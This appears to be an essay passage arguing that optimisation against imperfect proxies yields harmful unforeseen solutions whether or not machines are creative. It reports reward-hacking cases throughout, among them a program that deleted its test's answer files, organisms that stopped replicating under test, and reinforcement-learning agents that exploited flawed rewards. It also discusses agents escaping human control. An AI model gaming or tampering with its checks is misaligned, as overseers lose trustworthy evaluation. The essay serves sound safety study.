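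Jones and colleagues partly made up for this. They measured how close each test query came to producing the bad output, and extrapolated from the ten worst. Their forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. But they had to specify the behaviour first, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. The method is useful for estimating how often a known kind of failure will occur, but it is not much help with a solution that nobody has thought of.

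The table also assumes that loopholes outscore intended solutions. Many checks only pass or fail a candidate. If the program accepts the first candidate that passes, and both loopholes and intended solutions pass, then extra draws do not favour the loophole. Iyengar's formula for this case is

S = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N),

where S is the chance of ending with a correct answer, s is the chance that a given candidate passes, and a is the chance that it passes and is also correct. As N grows, S approaches a/s. With the numbers above, a/s is 0.1/0.1001, or 99.9%, so the program would return a loophole about once in a thousand runs, even with a limit of 100,000 draws. The same generator and the same loophole thus give a risk of 0.1% under one selection rule and 99.995% under another. Selection for the maximum is what makes a rare loophole likely.

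Even a pass-or-fail check lets through a fair number of wrong solutions. Stroebl and colleagues had language models write at least 200 programs for each task in a standard benchmark, then ran the programs that passed its tests through a much larger set, which some failed. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list, and a program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers had passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The share of wrong programs among those that passed rose with the number of attempts, because the models soon solved the easy tasks and more of the passing programs for the remaining tasks were wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar problem in mathematics, where the gap between automatic and manual marking persisted however many answers the researchers sampled.

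Stroebl and colleagues found that the less often a model solved a task properly, the more often its passing programs were wrong. They suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well. These were ordinary bugs in small programs and harmed nobody, but they show that a generator needs no special ingenuity to pass a test and miss its purpose.

Finally, most searches do not draw candidates independently. Evolution and reinforcement learning build on whatever scored well before. If partial versions of a loophole already score a little better than their rivals, such a search will reach it much faster than the table suggests. If nothing similar to the loophole scores well, the search may never find it, as with the Lego robot when it was rewarded only for stacking. The table's figures are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit for systems that learn.

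### Why designers fail to foresee the solution

A spectator can be confident that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without knowing a single move it will play. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play them, and so would be as strong as the program. Designers are in a similar position with a system that searches better than they do. They can predict that it will reach a high U, but not how. In chess this hardly matters, because winning is the only goal. But when U is an imperfect proxy for V, designers who can predict a high U still know little about V.

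Designers sometimes identify likely loopholes in advance, but they often miss them. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests several reasons. One is that people look for options they would want. Someone with a stuck jar does not consider dynamite, and has little reason to. Another is that people rarely consider options outside usual human experience, in which hardly any problem has a molecular solution.

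Arbital raises the objection to its own account that if people could think only of options they liked, a chess player could never work out an opponent's best move. It answers that seeing things from another point of view takes deliberate effort, which people may not make for a machine they feel warmly about. People also have practice imagining rivals who want them to lose, but none imagining anyone who wants tiny smiley faces.

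A simpler mistake is to assume that something that helps achieve a goal is the best way to achieve it. Making people happy produces smiles, but a system built to maximise smiles may not make people happy, because something else may produce more. According to Arbital, many people stop after noticing that happiness produces smiles. They picture a system that produces smiles alongside other pursuits, when it chooses actions only by how many smiles they produce.

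These explanations are plausible, but Arbital itself calls them psychologising and cites no experiments. Its examples are proposals that critics had already identified as mistakes, so they don't show how often designers think of the strange option and exclude it.

### What undecidability proves

Two theorems bear on Lehman and colleagues' point that people often have to run a program to learn its outcome. In 1936 Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. So no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever produce a harmful solution.

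The theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but they do not show that any particular program is beyond analysis. Engineers can prove useful things about programs they have written with proof in mind. The theorems also do not apply to a search with a fixed number of draws on a computer with finite memory. Such a search always stops, so running it shows what it returns. The obstacle is the amount of computation this takes, since nobody may know a quicker way to get the answer.

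Running a search in a simulator first can be a good safeguard if the simulator offers the same options as the real world. In Yudkowsky's smile example, it would not. Undecidability is a reason for designers not to count on a universal checker, but it doesn't show how common harmful solutions are. The more ordinary reason designers miss harmful solutions is that Y is so large.

### Objections

This argument shows only that harm is possible, since the figure of one in 10,000 was an assumption and premises 3 and 4 are false of many tasks. But Samuel concluded that machines which originate nothing pose no danger of their own, and a possible route to harm is enough to show that this does not follow. Experiments with evolutionary algorithms and simple learning systems provide some of the evidence on how often searches actually take such routes.

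Whether a solution is unforeseen depends on the observer. Yudkowsky thought of the encryption devices, so they were not unforeseen by everyone. The relevant observers, however, are the people who could exclude the solution, and a warning that never reaches them does not help. Lehman and colleagues also note that people overestimate how predictable an event was once they know that it happened. The upturned brick, for example, seems an obvious risk to anyone who has just read about it. A designer who expects a loophole without knowing which one can at least limit what the system is able to affect.

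Most surprises are harmless, as move 37 was. The definition of an unforeseen maximum deals with this by requiring that y* be poor by V, and premise 5 excludes cases where people can step in. A long list of machine surprises is therefore weak evidence of danger unless someone has checked each one against these requirements.

Creativity is not necessary for the danger, but it could make the danger worse, because a more inventive generator might produce loopholes more often or reach stranger ones. Some of the remedies that Arbital lists limit the search. One is to confine the system to a set of approved options, which makes Y smaller. Another is mild optimisation, which means stopping short of the maximum. Stopping the search in the table after 100 draws would be a crude version of this, and it would cut the chance of returning a loophole from nearly 100% to 1%. Arbital warns that mild optimisation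 is not sufficient alone, because an option that scores only moderately well on U can still be bad by V.

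## Unforeseen solutions found by evolution and simple learning systems

The rate of one loophole in 10,000 draws was an assumption, but evolutionary algorithms have found real loopholes. They change digital genomes at random and breed from the ones that score best, and almost nobody credits that procedure with insight. Even Lehman and colleagues, who call evolution creative, write that it "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity".

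"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" collects 32 first-hand accounts representing the work of more than 50 researchers. The organisers chose them from 90 submissions to a call for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, and sorted them into four categories. The first is misspecified fitness functions, where the measure diverged from what the experimenter wanted. The second, which they call unintended debugging, covers cases where the search exploited errors in a simulator or in hardware. The other two are legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resembled biology. The organisers think the field's most common surprise is probably the divergence between what researchers mean to select and what they do select.

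They chose the standard definition of creativity to avoid "a semantic and philosophical quagmire". Using it implies nothing about what happens inside the algorithm, so someone who holds the deflationary view can accept all of their cases.

### Creatures that fell over

In *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) bred simulated animals by copying, mutating and combining the genomes of the fittest. Their bodies were connected blocks, and small neural networks turned the joints. To get them to walk, he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He had hoped for limbs or snake-like movements. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures instead became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to carry them further.

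When a uniform tower of height h metres topples, its centre moves sideways by about h/2 metres. Over ten seconds, this gives an average speed of about h/20 metres per second, so a taller tower always scores better. Sims responded by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that it could no longer gain speed by falling.

Sims had similar trouble with other simulated creatures. Some swimmers twitched small body parts very fast. The simulator calculated movement with a simple step-by-step method, and at high speeds its errors built up and gave the creatures free energy. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, and an error in the collision code threw them into the air. After Sims fixed these bugs, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. Sims wrote that any bugs in a simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving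 creatures".

Peter Krcah built on this work and tried to breed creatures that jumped as high as possible. He first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the winner was a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing, since its lowest block stayed where it was.

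Some of the new scores were nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched the creatures, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Both of his scoring rules measured the height of some part of the body, and a long enough body can reach a great height without jumping. Lehman and colleagues don't report a third rule.

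### Programs that passed their tests

GenProg repairs faulty computer programs by evolving changes to their code. Its fitness function is the number of tests a changed program passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, using tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

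In other repair experiments, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared, although the programs were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the files when it ran. The function gave a perfect score when the files were missing, so every other candidate got one too.

The empty list passed the test as written, whereas the deletion changed what the test compared. Interfering with the test took only a random change to some code and permission to delete files, although people might expect it to require some understanding of tests.

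A third project limited the processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Lehman and colleagues report that the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs in all these cases by updating the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour.

### Carbon atoms at a single point

The computer scientist William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for new low-energy structures of carbon, similar to the hollow molecules called buckyballs. The fitness function was the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms. The algorithm returned an arrangement with very low energy in which all the atoms occupied the same point in space.

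The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physics model had allowed it. The physicists changed the model to prevent atoms from overlapping. In the next run, the algorithm again found very low energies by breaking a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

Experts had checked this model, but presumably only against arrangements a physicist would consider. In the notation of the unforeseen maximum, they had tested it on X, while the algorithm searched Y. Lehman and colleagues make a similar point about a lens system that performed twice as well as earlier designs but included a lens more than 20 metres thick. Experts often don't exclude absurd solutions because it never occurs to them that anyone would propose one.

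### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria studied computer programs that copy themselves. They have no fitness function, so this case falls outside the strict definition of search, but copying speed determines which programs spread, as a score would. Programs could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to remove that advantage so that he could study resistance to harmful mutations alone. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

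Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms now stopped copying themselves whenever they received those inputs. He changed the test to use random inputs, like those in the normal environment. This helped, but speeds kept rising because some organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

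Lehman and colleagues call this playing dead, and elsewhere they write of evolution's "creative mischief", but no such motive is needed to explain it. Some mutants happened to stop copying themselves on the test inputs. Ofria's procedure deleted organisms that copied quickly during the test, so it selected for those that copied quickly at other times.

### Why the loophole often comes first

The calculation for random draws assumed that loopholes were a thousand times rarer than intended solutions. In many of these cases, loopholes were probably more common. A creature needs coordinated joints to walk but only a high centre of gravity to fall over. Lehman and colleagues remark that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than doing the task.

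In one harmless case, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels on small physical robots. They expected the robots to steer smoothly toward a lamp, but many spun their way there. Watson and Ficici found that connections that produce spinning take up a very large part of the space of possible genomes, whereas smooth steering requires a delicate balance and takes up a tiny part. Spinning also turned out to be more reliable. The search favoured the more common solution, and would have done so even if that solution had been harmful.

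Newer forms of evolutionary search still find loopholes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes the mutations, to 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. They also saw a "cheating phenomenon", which they trace partly to checks that test a condition at a limited number of points. For example, if a function must never be negative but the program checks this only at whole numbers, a function that dips below zero between 3 and 4 will pass.

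### What Pan and colleagues measured

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a more capable search is more likely to exploit a bad objective, which anecdotes cannot show. They used reinforcement learning in four simulated settings, where agents controlled cars in traffic, set COVID restrictions for a population based on Austin, Texas, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and played the Atari game Riverraid. For each setting, the researchers defined a true reward and one or more flawed proxies, then trained each agent on a proxy and scored it by the true reward.

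They define optimisation power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search, which is close to the size of Y. They increased it mostly by enlarging the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The table gives their results for all nine proxies.

| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
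| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
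| Insulin | Rewards low medical risk instead of low cost | Yes | No |

An agent that controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp, with average speed as its proxy, changed its behaviour suddenly as network size increased. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose that ten cars average 20 metres per second if one of them merges, and that the other nine travel at 25 if it stays on the ramp. The average over all ten is then 22.5, so the proxy improves even though one car never joins the highway. A developer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of the change.

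Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. In Riverraid, with the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. In the traffic task, finer control of acceleration reduced the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. More COVID testing gave the agent better information but slightly reduced the true reward.

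The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, even in fully trained agents, and negatively correlated only for the speed proxy at the merge. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they report in detail scored under 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

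Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the COVID case, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. The researchers counted this as worse because early restrictions may be unpopular. In the insulin case, the larger network reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. At the researchers' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit is worth about 4,200 units, and the larger network's treatment cost more than it saved. Many patients would still prefer it. The car stuck on the ramp is much better evidence because no commuter wants cars to get stuck there.

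### What later work found

Later experiments confirm that optimizing hard for a proxy can produce less of what people want. They do not support a general rule that this decline is sudden or that larger systems do worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked with language models. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller reward models trained on its verdicts served as proxies. When the researchers drew n answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the true score followed

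R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises to a peak at d = α/2β and then declines smoothly. The curve was fairly predictable, too. Gao and colleagues chose this form using up to 1,000 answers per question and then tested it successfully at up to 60,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same d as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger one exploited the proxy no more than the smaller did.

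Gao and colleagues' findings do not directly contradict those of Pan and colleagues, who found sudden changes between networks of different sizes. Gao and colleagues followed one model as selection became stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation increases.

As of 2026, the evidence on model size is mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold in one environment, where models exploited the proxy at a rate of 0.48 at 7 billion parameters and 0.65 at 14 billion. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploitation became less common as models grew but never disappeared. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that, with one kind of judge, the largest model reached the highest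 peak but started to decline first, at about step 130 of training, versus about step 320 for a model half its size. A review, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), draws no general conclusion about the effect of size, because models that differ in size usually also differ in training and other respects.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, returned to the traffic, COVID and insulin simulations to look for a remedy. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward under familiar behaviour, such as ordinary human driving, but optimisation then moves the system away from that behaviour. They trained agents on the proxy minus a penalty for visiting situations that a familiar policy would rarely reach. These agents scored higher on the true reward than agents trained on the proxy alone. The penalty keeps the search close to familiar behaviour, so the harm a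 bad proxy does depends partly on how far designers let the search move away from it.

### How much weight the cases can bear

Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and published what they call a "greatest hits" selection. The collection cannot show how often surprises occur, because nobody knows how many evolutionary runs went as planned in the same years. They conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution. They may be right, but they could have collected 32 similarly striking cases whether one run in ten went wrong or one in ten thousand. They suggest a survey of how often researchers experience surprise.

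Many failures also never reach print, because researchers tend to fix the bug, run the experiment again and publish the version that worked. Pan and colleagues do report how many proxies they tested, and five of the nine caused harm. But they deliberately built all nine to be flawed, so this figure does not measure how often proxies go wrong when designers are trying to get them right.

These cases look more foreseeable in hindsight than they were. Krcah had just closed one loophole, knew that tall bodies were the problem, and was still surprised by the second. But Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do, although it still sometimes surprises them. Whether a solution is unforeseen therefore depends partly on the researcher's experience, and some of these would not have surprised a veteran.

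Almost all the damage stayed inside a simulation. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which the simulator recorded as a perfectly gentle stop. On a real ship this software could have killed the pilot. The deleted text files were an exception because they were real files, but losing them only spoiled an experiment.

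### Whether the search had to be creative

In Sims's first runs, four of the five premises behind the independence claim were true. He selected creatures by their speed, the algorithm could build bodies he had not considered, toppling towers scored well but were useless to him, and the search ran long enough to produce them. The fifth premise, that the system can act before anyone stops it, was false because the towers existed only in a simulator and Sims could change the rules whenever he liked, which had nothing to do with how creative the algorithm was.

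As a claim about how unforeseen solutions arise, the independence claim holds whether or not evolution is creative. Someone might object that evolution is creative, so these cases do not separate danger from creativity. Campbell, who traced all real gains in knowledge to blind variation and selection, would have had some sympathy with this objection. But if mutating code and counting passed tests is not creative, then a search without creativity deleted its own answer key. Calling that process creative would make almost any machine search creative too, and the deflationary view would no longer describe the systems that were supposed to be safe.

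A more careful defender of the deflationary view could accept all this but object that the loopholes were crude. Random mutation can easily stumble on falling over or returning nothing, but it would never complete the long sequences of steps that serious harm outside a simulator may require. Georgiev and colleagues found something similar with legitimate solutions. On an easy problem, a cheap language model matched an expensive one with about twice as many attempts, but on a harder problem the cheap one never produced the most elaborate constructions.

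## Whether the danger depends on what machines are said to lack

If random mutation finds only crude loopholes, a defender of the deflationary view could say that longer and more harmful plans require creativity. Philosophers who deny that machines are creative say that machines lack things such as agency, curiosity and a place in a human community. If a long and harmful plan requires one of these, the deflationary view is reassuring.

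For each quality machines are said to lack, one can ask whether a harmful unforeseen solution could arise without it, and whether adding it would increase or reduce the danger. AlphaGo's move 37 is a good test case because experts had not foreseen it, its value depended on what would happen many moves later, and the search that produced it is public knowledge.

### How AlphaGo found move 37

*Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) describes how AlphaGo searched for moves in Go. Players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and a position typically allows about 250 moves. No computer can follow every continuation, so AlphaGo used two neural networks to narrow the search. The company DeepMind trained the first, the policy network, on 28.4 million positions from professional games until it predicted the expert's next move 56% of the time. The network then played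 30 million games against earlier versions of itself. DeepMind trained the second, the value network, to estimate the chance of winning from a given position. The training used 30 million positions, each from a different game, because a network trained on many positions from the same game had memorised the results.

To choose a move, AlphaGo simulates possible continuations. Each simulation follows one branch of a tree of possible games, adds a new position at the end, and evaluates it by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out from there. AlphaGo then updates the average result of every move on that branch. The next simulation tries the move a with the highest value of

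Q(a) + c · P(a) · √n / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move, P(a) is the probability the policy network gives it, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried it, n is the total number of simulations from this position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves to which the policy network gives a high probability, but it shrinks each time the search tries them.

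This lets the search eventually try a strange move. If a familiar move has P = 0.5, a strange one has P = 0.0001, and both have a Q of zero, the value of an even game, then, ignoring other moves, the search first tries the strange move after about 5,000 simulations of the familiar one, when 0.5/(1 + N) falls below 0.0001. If the result is good, the strange move's Q rises and the search simulates it more often. Once the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, because a few odd results can distort an average more easily than a count.

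AlphaGo's developers later said that the program had estimated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. The move was on the fifth line from the edge, while a Go proverb recommends the third line for territory and the fourth for influence. According to Halina, the exploration term let AlphaGo simulate moves that its policy network would not recommend.

The Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *Beyond the AI paradox* gives two readings of AlphaGo's play. The first is that AlphaGo pushed beyond conventional thinking, as creative people do. The second is that this was "simply an unexpected move" from an algorithm built to maximise its chances of winning. The move was unexpected on both readings, and the danger requires only that kind of novelty.

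### Agency and responsibility

The philosopher Berys Gaut argues that novelty and value are not enough for creativity. An oyster may produce a beautiful new pearl, but nobody would call the oyster creative, because it is not an agent acting for a purpose. Brainard's *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* also reports what Gaut calls the ignorance principle, that someone being creative cannot know in advance both exactly what they are aiming at and exactly how to achieve it. Brainard illustrates this with two carpenters who build equally beautiful dollhouses. One follows a plan from a library book. Only the other builds creatively, because she starts with a vague idea and works out the rest as she goes.

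Paul and Stokes also think that creativity requires an agent. They point out that "creative" is a word of praise, and people deserve praise only for what they are responsible for. *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* applies this to programs that generate pictures. Viewers may find a picture serene or arresting and credit the programmers with creativity, yet hesitate to credit the program. Paul and Stokes think this hesitation is justified.

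Brainard asks what kind of responsibility this would be. She draws on the philosopher Gary Watson's account, in which an action is attributable to an agent if it reveals what the agent stands for. The philosopher Susan Wolf sets a higher standard, reserving praise for those who can perceive and appreciate the same world as we do. Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese and got a funny one. She denies that the sonnet reveals any love of cheese in ChatGPT, which cannot taste it, so the sonnet fails both tests.

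These are reasonable accounts of praise, but harm can occur without anyone deserving blame. A program that GenProg had mutated deleted the answer files, though no agent intended it. Like Gaut's oyster, bacteria have no purpose when they evolve resistance to antibiotics, but patients die as a result.

A machine can also reach a harmful solution while pursuing a purpose that is entirely someone else's, as in Wiener's bottle factory. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, observe that creative programs generally cannot explain why they create without referring to their designers' values and goals. Samuel said much the same about his checkers program.

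Agency could make the danger larger or smaller, depending on the agent's purposes. A machine whose purposes opposed its designers' could deliberately look for harmful solutions and hide them, which mutation cannot do. A machine that shared its designers' purposes might reject a loophole. Responsibility in the philosophers' sense would mainly change whom people may blame, and would reduce the danger only if the machine changed its behaviour in response.

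The usual argument against machine creativity is that creativity requires agency, agency is a capacity for intentional action, and intentional action requires mental states, which machines are unlikely to have. *Creativity, Agency, and AI* argues that this reasoning is less clear than it looks. Safety work does not have to wait for this dispute to be settled, because the deleted files would be lost whichever side is right.

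### Curiosity and motivation

Brainard herself adds curiosity, a motivation to pursue things such as knowledge and understanding. Her second carpenter builds partly because she wants to see what she can make. Brainard argues that an AI model pursues nothing unless someone tells it to. It may have inherited preferences from the people who wrote its training data, but those preferences do not matter to it. She concludes that "AI can create, but it cannot be creative".

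Brainard limits this to the language models available to the public in the summer of 2023, and part of her evidence is now out of date. She relied on a finding that GPT-4 had no "inner dialogue", meaning it did not store intermediate steps of reasoning or revisit its answers unprompted. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes systems that do both. A program runs a language model in a loop, carries out the actions the model writes, such as a search or a piece of code, and adds the results to the next prompt. The model can test an answer and try another approach before replying to the user.

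Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish two perspectives on creativity. From the functionalist perspective, as they call it, creativity depends on whether the output is novel, valuable and surprising, and they think language-model agents already have some of it. From the ontological perspective, it depends on the process and on who or what carries it out. Here they find that agents lack intrinsic motivation, continual learning from experience, and intentions or a personality, and they link all three gaps to the absence of consciousness.

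Franceschelli and Musolesi define intrinsic motivation as an interest in the task for its own sake, which may lead someone to change the task into a more enjoyable one. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long added rewards for exploring unfamiliar situations, but Franceschelli and Musolesi regard this as an approximation of intrinsic motivation. But the approximation is enough to produce unforeseen solutions. AlphaGo, for example, had no interest in Go, only an exploration term that favoured moves it had seldom simulated.

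Real intrinsic motivation would probably increase the danger. Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that a task an agent enjoys may be useless, or far from what people asked for, "potentially allowing agents to escape human control". The deflationary view offers some comfort here, because a machine without interests of its own will not abandon its task for a more enjoyable one, though it may still carry out the assigned task in a ruinous way.

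Continual learning could reduce the danger or increase it. In most current agents, the language model's parameters stay the same after each task, so the model itself does not learn from experience. A system that did could learn to avoid a loophole its designers had rejected. But it would also keep changing after it was tested, so the test results would gradually stop applying. Franceschelli and Musolesi are most worried about an agent that sets its own goals and develops its own reward functions. Its designers could not rely on the objective they had written, however carefully they had worded it.

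### A place in a human community

In MIT Technology Review's *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (2019), Sean Dorrance Kelly argues that creativity depends partly on how other people receive the work. His example is the composer Arnold Schoenberg, who found a new method of composing. Kelly thinks Schoenberg counts as a great innovator because listeners could hear in the music a vision of what the world should be. He accepts that people could easily build a machine that changes its own rules of composition and writes music just as different from what came before. But he thinks no one who knew that an algorithm had produced the music could accept it as a vision of human good.

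Kelly calls Go a "toy domain". A strategy in Go is good if and only if it wins, so AlphaGo could succeed without changing anyone's idea of success. He thinks the highest human creativity changes what people count as good.

A work of art may need a community's acceptance, but a solution can do harm without it. A car that stays on a ramp delays its passengers whether or not anyone sees a creative vision in it. Even a fraud that depends on people's reactions only has to fool its victims.

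Making a machine more sensitive to what people accept would probably reduce the danger, because the machine could discard solutions they would object to. But that sensitivity could also help it present a bad solution as a good one. And a machine that could change people's standards, as Schoenberg did in music, could change the standards its designers use to judge it.

### Insight, and whose space changes

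Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who wrote about creativity and computers, divided creative ideas into three kinds by how people arrive at them, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) gives examples of each. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas, as when Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within a conceptual space, a set of basic elements and rules for combining them. Dickens explored English grammar when he put seven adjectives before the noun to describe Scrooge. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Schoenberg dropped the rule that a piece begins and ends in the same key, and Nikolai Lobachevsky dropped one of Euclid's axioms.

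Halina argues that AlphaGo was responsible for transformational creativity, even though Move 37 was legal under the ordinary rules of Go and so looks like exploration. She relies on Boden's description of a conceptual space as a disciplined way of thinking that a social group knows and values. AlphaGo changed how professionals think about Go, although the rules stayed the same. For example, it often leaves a local exchange earlier than they thought wise, and it plays repeatedly on the second line, which a proverb calls "the route to defeat".

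Franceschelli and Musolesi judge language-model agents more strictly. They say these agents can work between or beyond the examples in their training data, but cannot yet drop one of the dimensions that define a field. They count a physics formula that GPT-5.2 derived as the first kind of work, because the model spotted a pattern across known expressions and generalised it. They also admit that testing for transformational creativity may be an unsolvable problem, and they expect that developers could overcome many current limits within a few years.

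Part of this disagreement is about whether the space of possibilities that has to change is the machine's or people's. Move 37 was always among the options that AlphaGo could search, but almost no professional would have considered it. A search can therefore overturn people's ideas while following its own rules, and a harmful unforeseen solution doesn't require anything more.

Halina also compares AlphaGo with animals that appear to solve problems by insight. Some ravens reach food hanging on a long string by repeatedly pulling up a length and holding it underfoot, without apparent trial and error. Psychologists look for two abilities behind such behaviour. One is working through possible actions mentally before trying any, and Halina thinks AlphaGo's simulations amount to this. The other is a general understanding of how things work, which lets an animal apply what it learned in one setting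 to another. AlphaGo lacks this understanding. Human players can easily adjust to Tibetan Go, which awards extra points for holding all four corners, but AlphaGo cannot play it successfully.

Her comparison weakens the suggestion that uncreative search finds only crude loopholes. AlphaGo planned many moves ahead through simulation and estimates of value, without purposes, curiosity or an audience. The suggestion still has some force, because AlphaGo had an exact model of the game, whereas a long harmful plan in a hospital or a company would probably require a general understanding of such places. AlphaGo lacked that understanding, but a system could have it without being creative in Gaut's or Brainard's sense.

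Lacking human habits can even make a machine more likely to find unforeseen solutions. Functional fixedness is the tendency to see an object only in its usual role. In a classic experiment, people given a candle, matches and a box of tacks rarely thought to empty the box and fix it to the wall as a shelf. Halina suggests that proverbs and standard sequences have a similar effect on Go players, and that AlphaGo could avoid this effect because it learned from tens of millions of games against itself. Such habits also keep people from considering many harmful options.

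| Missing ingredient | Needed for a harmful unforeseen solution? | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and purposes | No | Larger danger if the purposes conflict with the designers', smaller if they agree |
| Responsibility | No | Little, unless the system responds to blame |
| Curiosity and intrinsic motivation | No | Probably larger |
| Continual learning | No | Either: corrections last, but old tests stop applying |
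| A place in a human community | No | Probably smaller, with some risk of persuasion |
| Changing the rules of a space | No | Probably larger |
| General understanding | Not for short routes, probably for long ones in open settings | Either: more harmful routes within reach, but a better grasp of the purpose |

Philosophers also disagree about whether anything harmful can be creative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Novitz denies that methods of torture can be creative. On his view, no harmful solution would be creative, even if a brilliant person devised it, so a lack of creativity could hardly prevent harm. Gaut allows that a method of torture can be creative, provided it is good of its kind. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird argue that even a torture device that does not work may be creative.

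### Whether designers can fence in a search

Boden's distinction also provides the best argument that creativity matters to safety. On this argument, people can contain machines that only explore, because exploration takes place within a space whose rules the designers have set. Designers can restrict that space in advance or prove something about everything in it. AlphaGo, for example, can only place a stone on one of 361 points or pass, so the worst it can do is lose a game. Transformation abandons a rule, and designers can prove very little about options that break rules they took for granted.

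This is right about Go. Nobody could check its 10^170 positions one by one, but a single proof covers them all, because no legal move does anything except change the board. A large space of possible moves can therefore be safe.

AI systems now work in spaces that are much larger than Go and contain harmful options as well as harmless ones. The space of all programs is one example. There are 2^n strings of n bits, so the strings of only 71 bytes, less than a line of text, outnumber the legal positions in Go. A kilobyte allows about 10^2,466 strings. Most of these strings are not working programs, but some are. A programming language is a conceptual space in Boden's sense, with basic elements and rules for combining them, and it contains every virus that anyone could write in that language. A search can reach a virus without breaking any rule of the language.

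The possible sequences of actions on a computer network multiply just as fast. Suppose an agent can choose from 100 commands at each step, far fewer than a real system offers. After 85 steps there are 100^85, or 10^170, possible sequences, about as many as there are positions in Go. Approving each command separately does not ensure that the sequence is safe. Reading a customer file and sending an email are both ordinary actions, but an agent that does one after the other may leak the file.

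Engineers can still prove things about particular programs, as they can despite Rice's theorem, and they can make these proofs easier by choosing a restricted language. But they cannot rely on inspecting the options, because the full space is too large.

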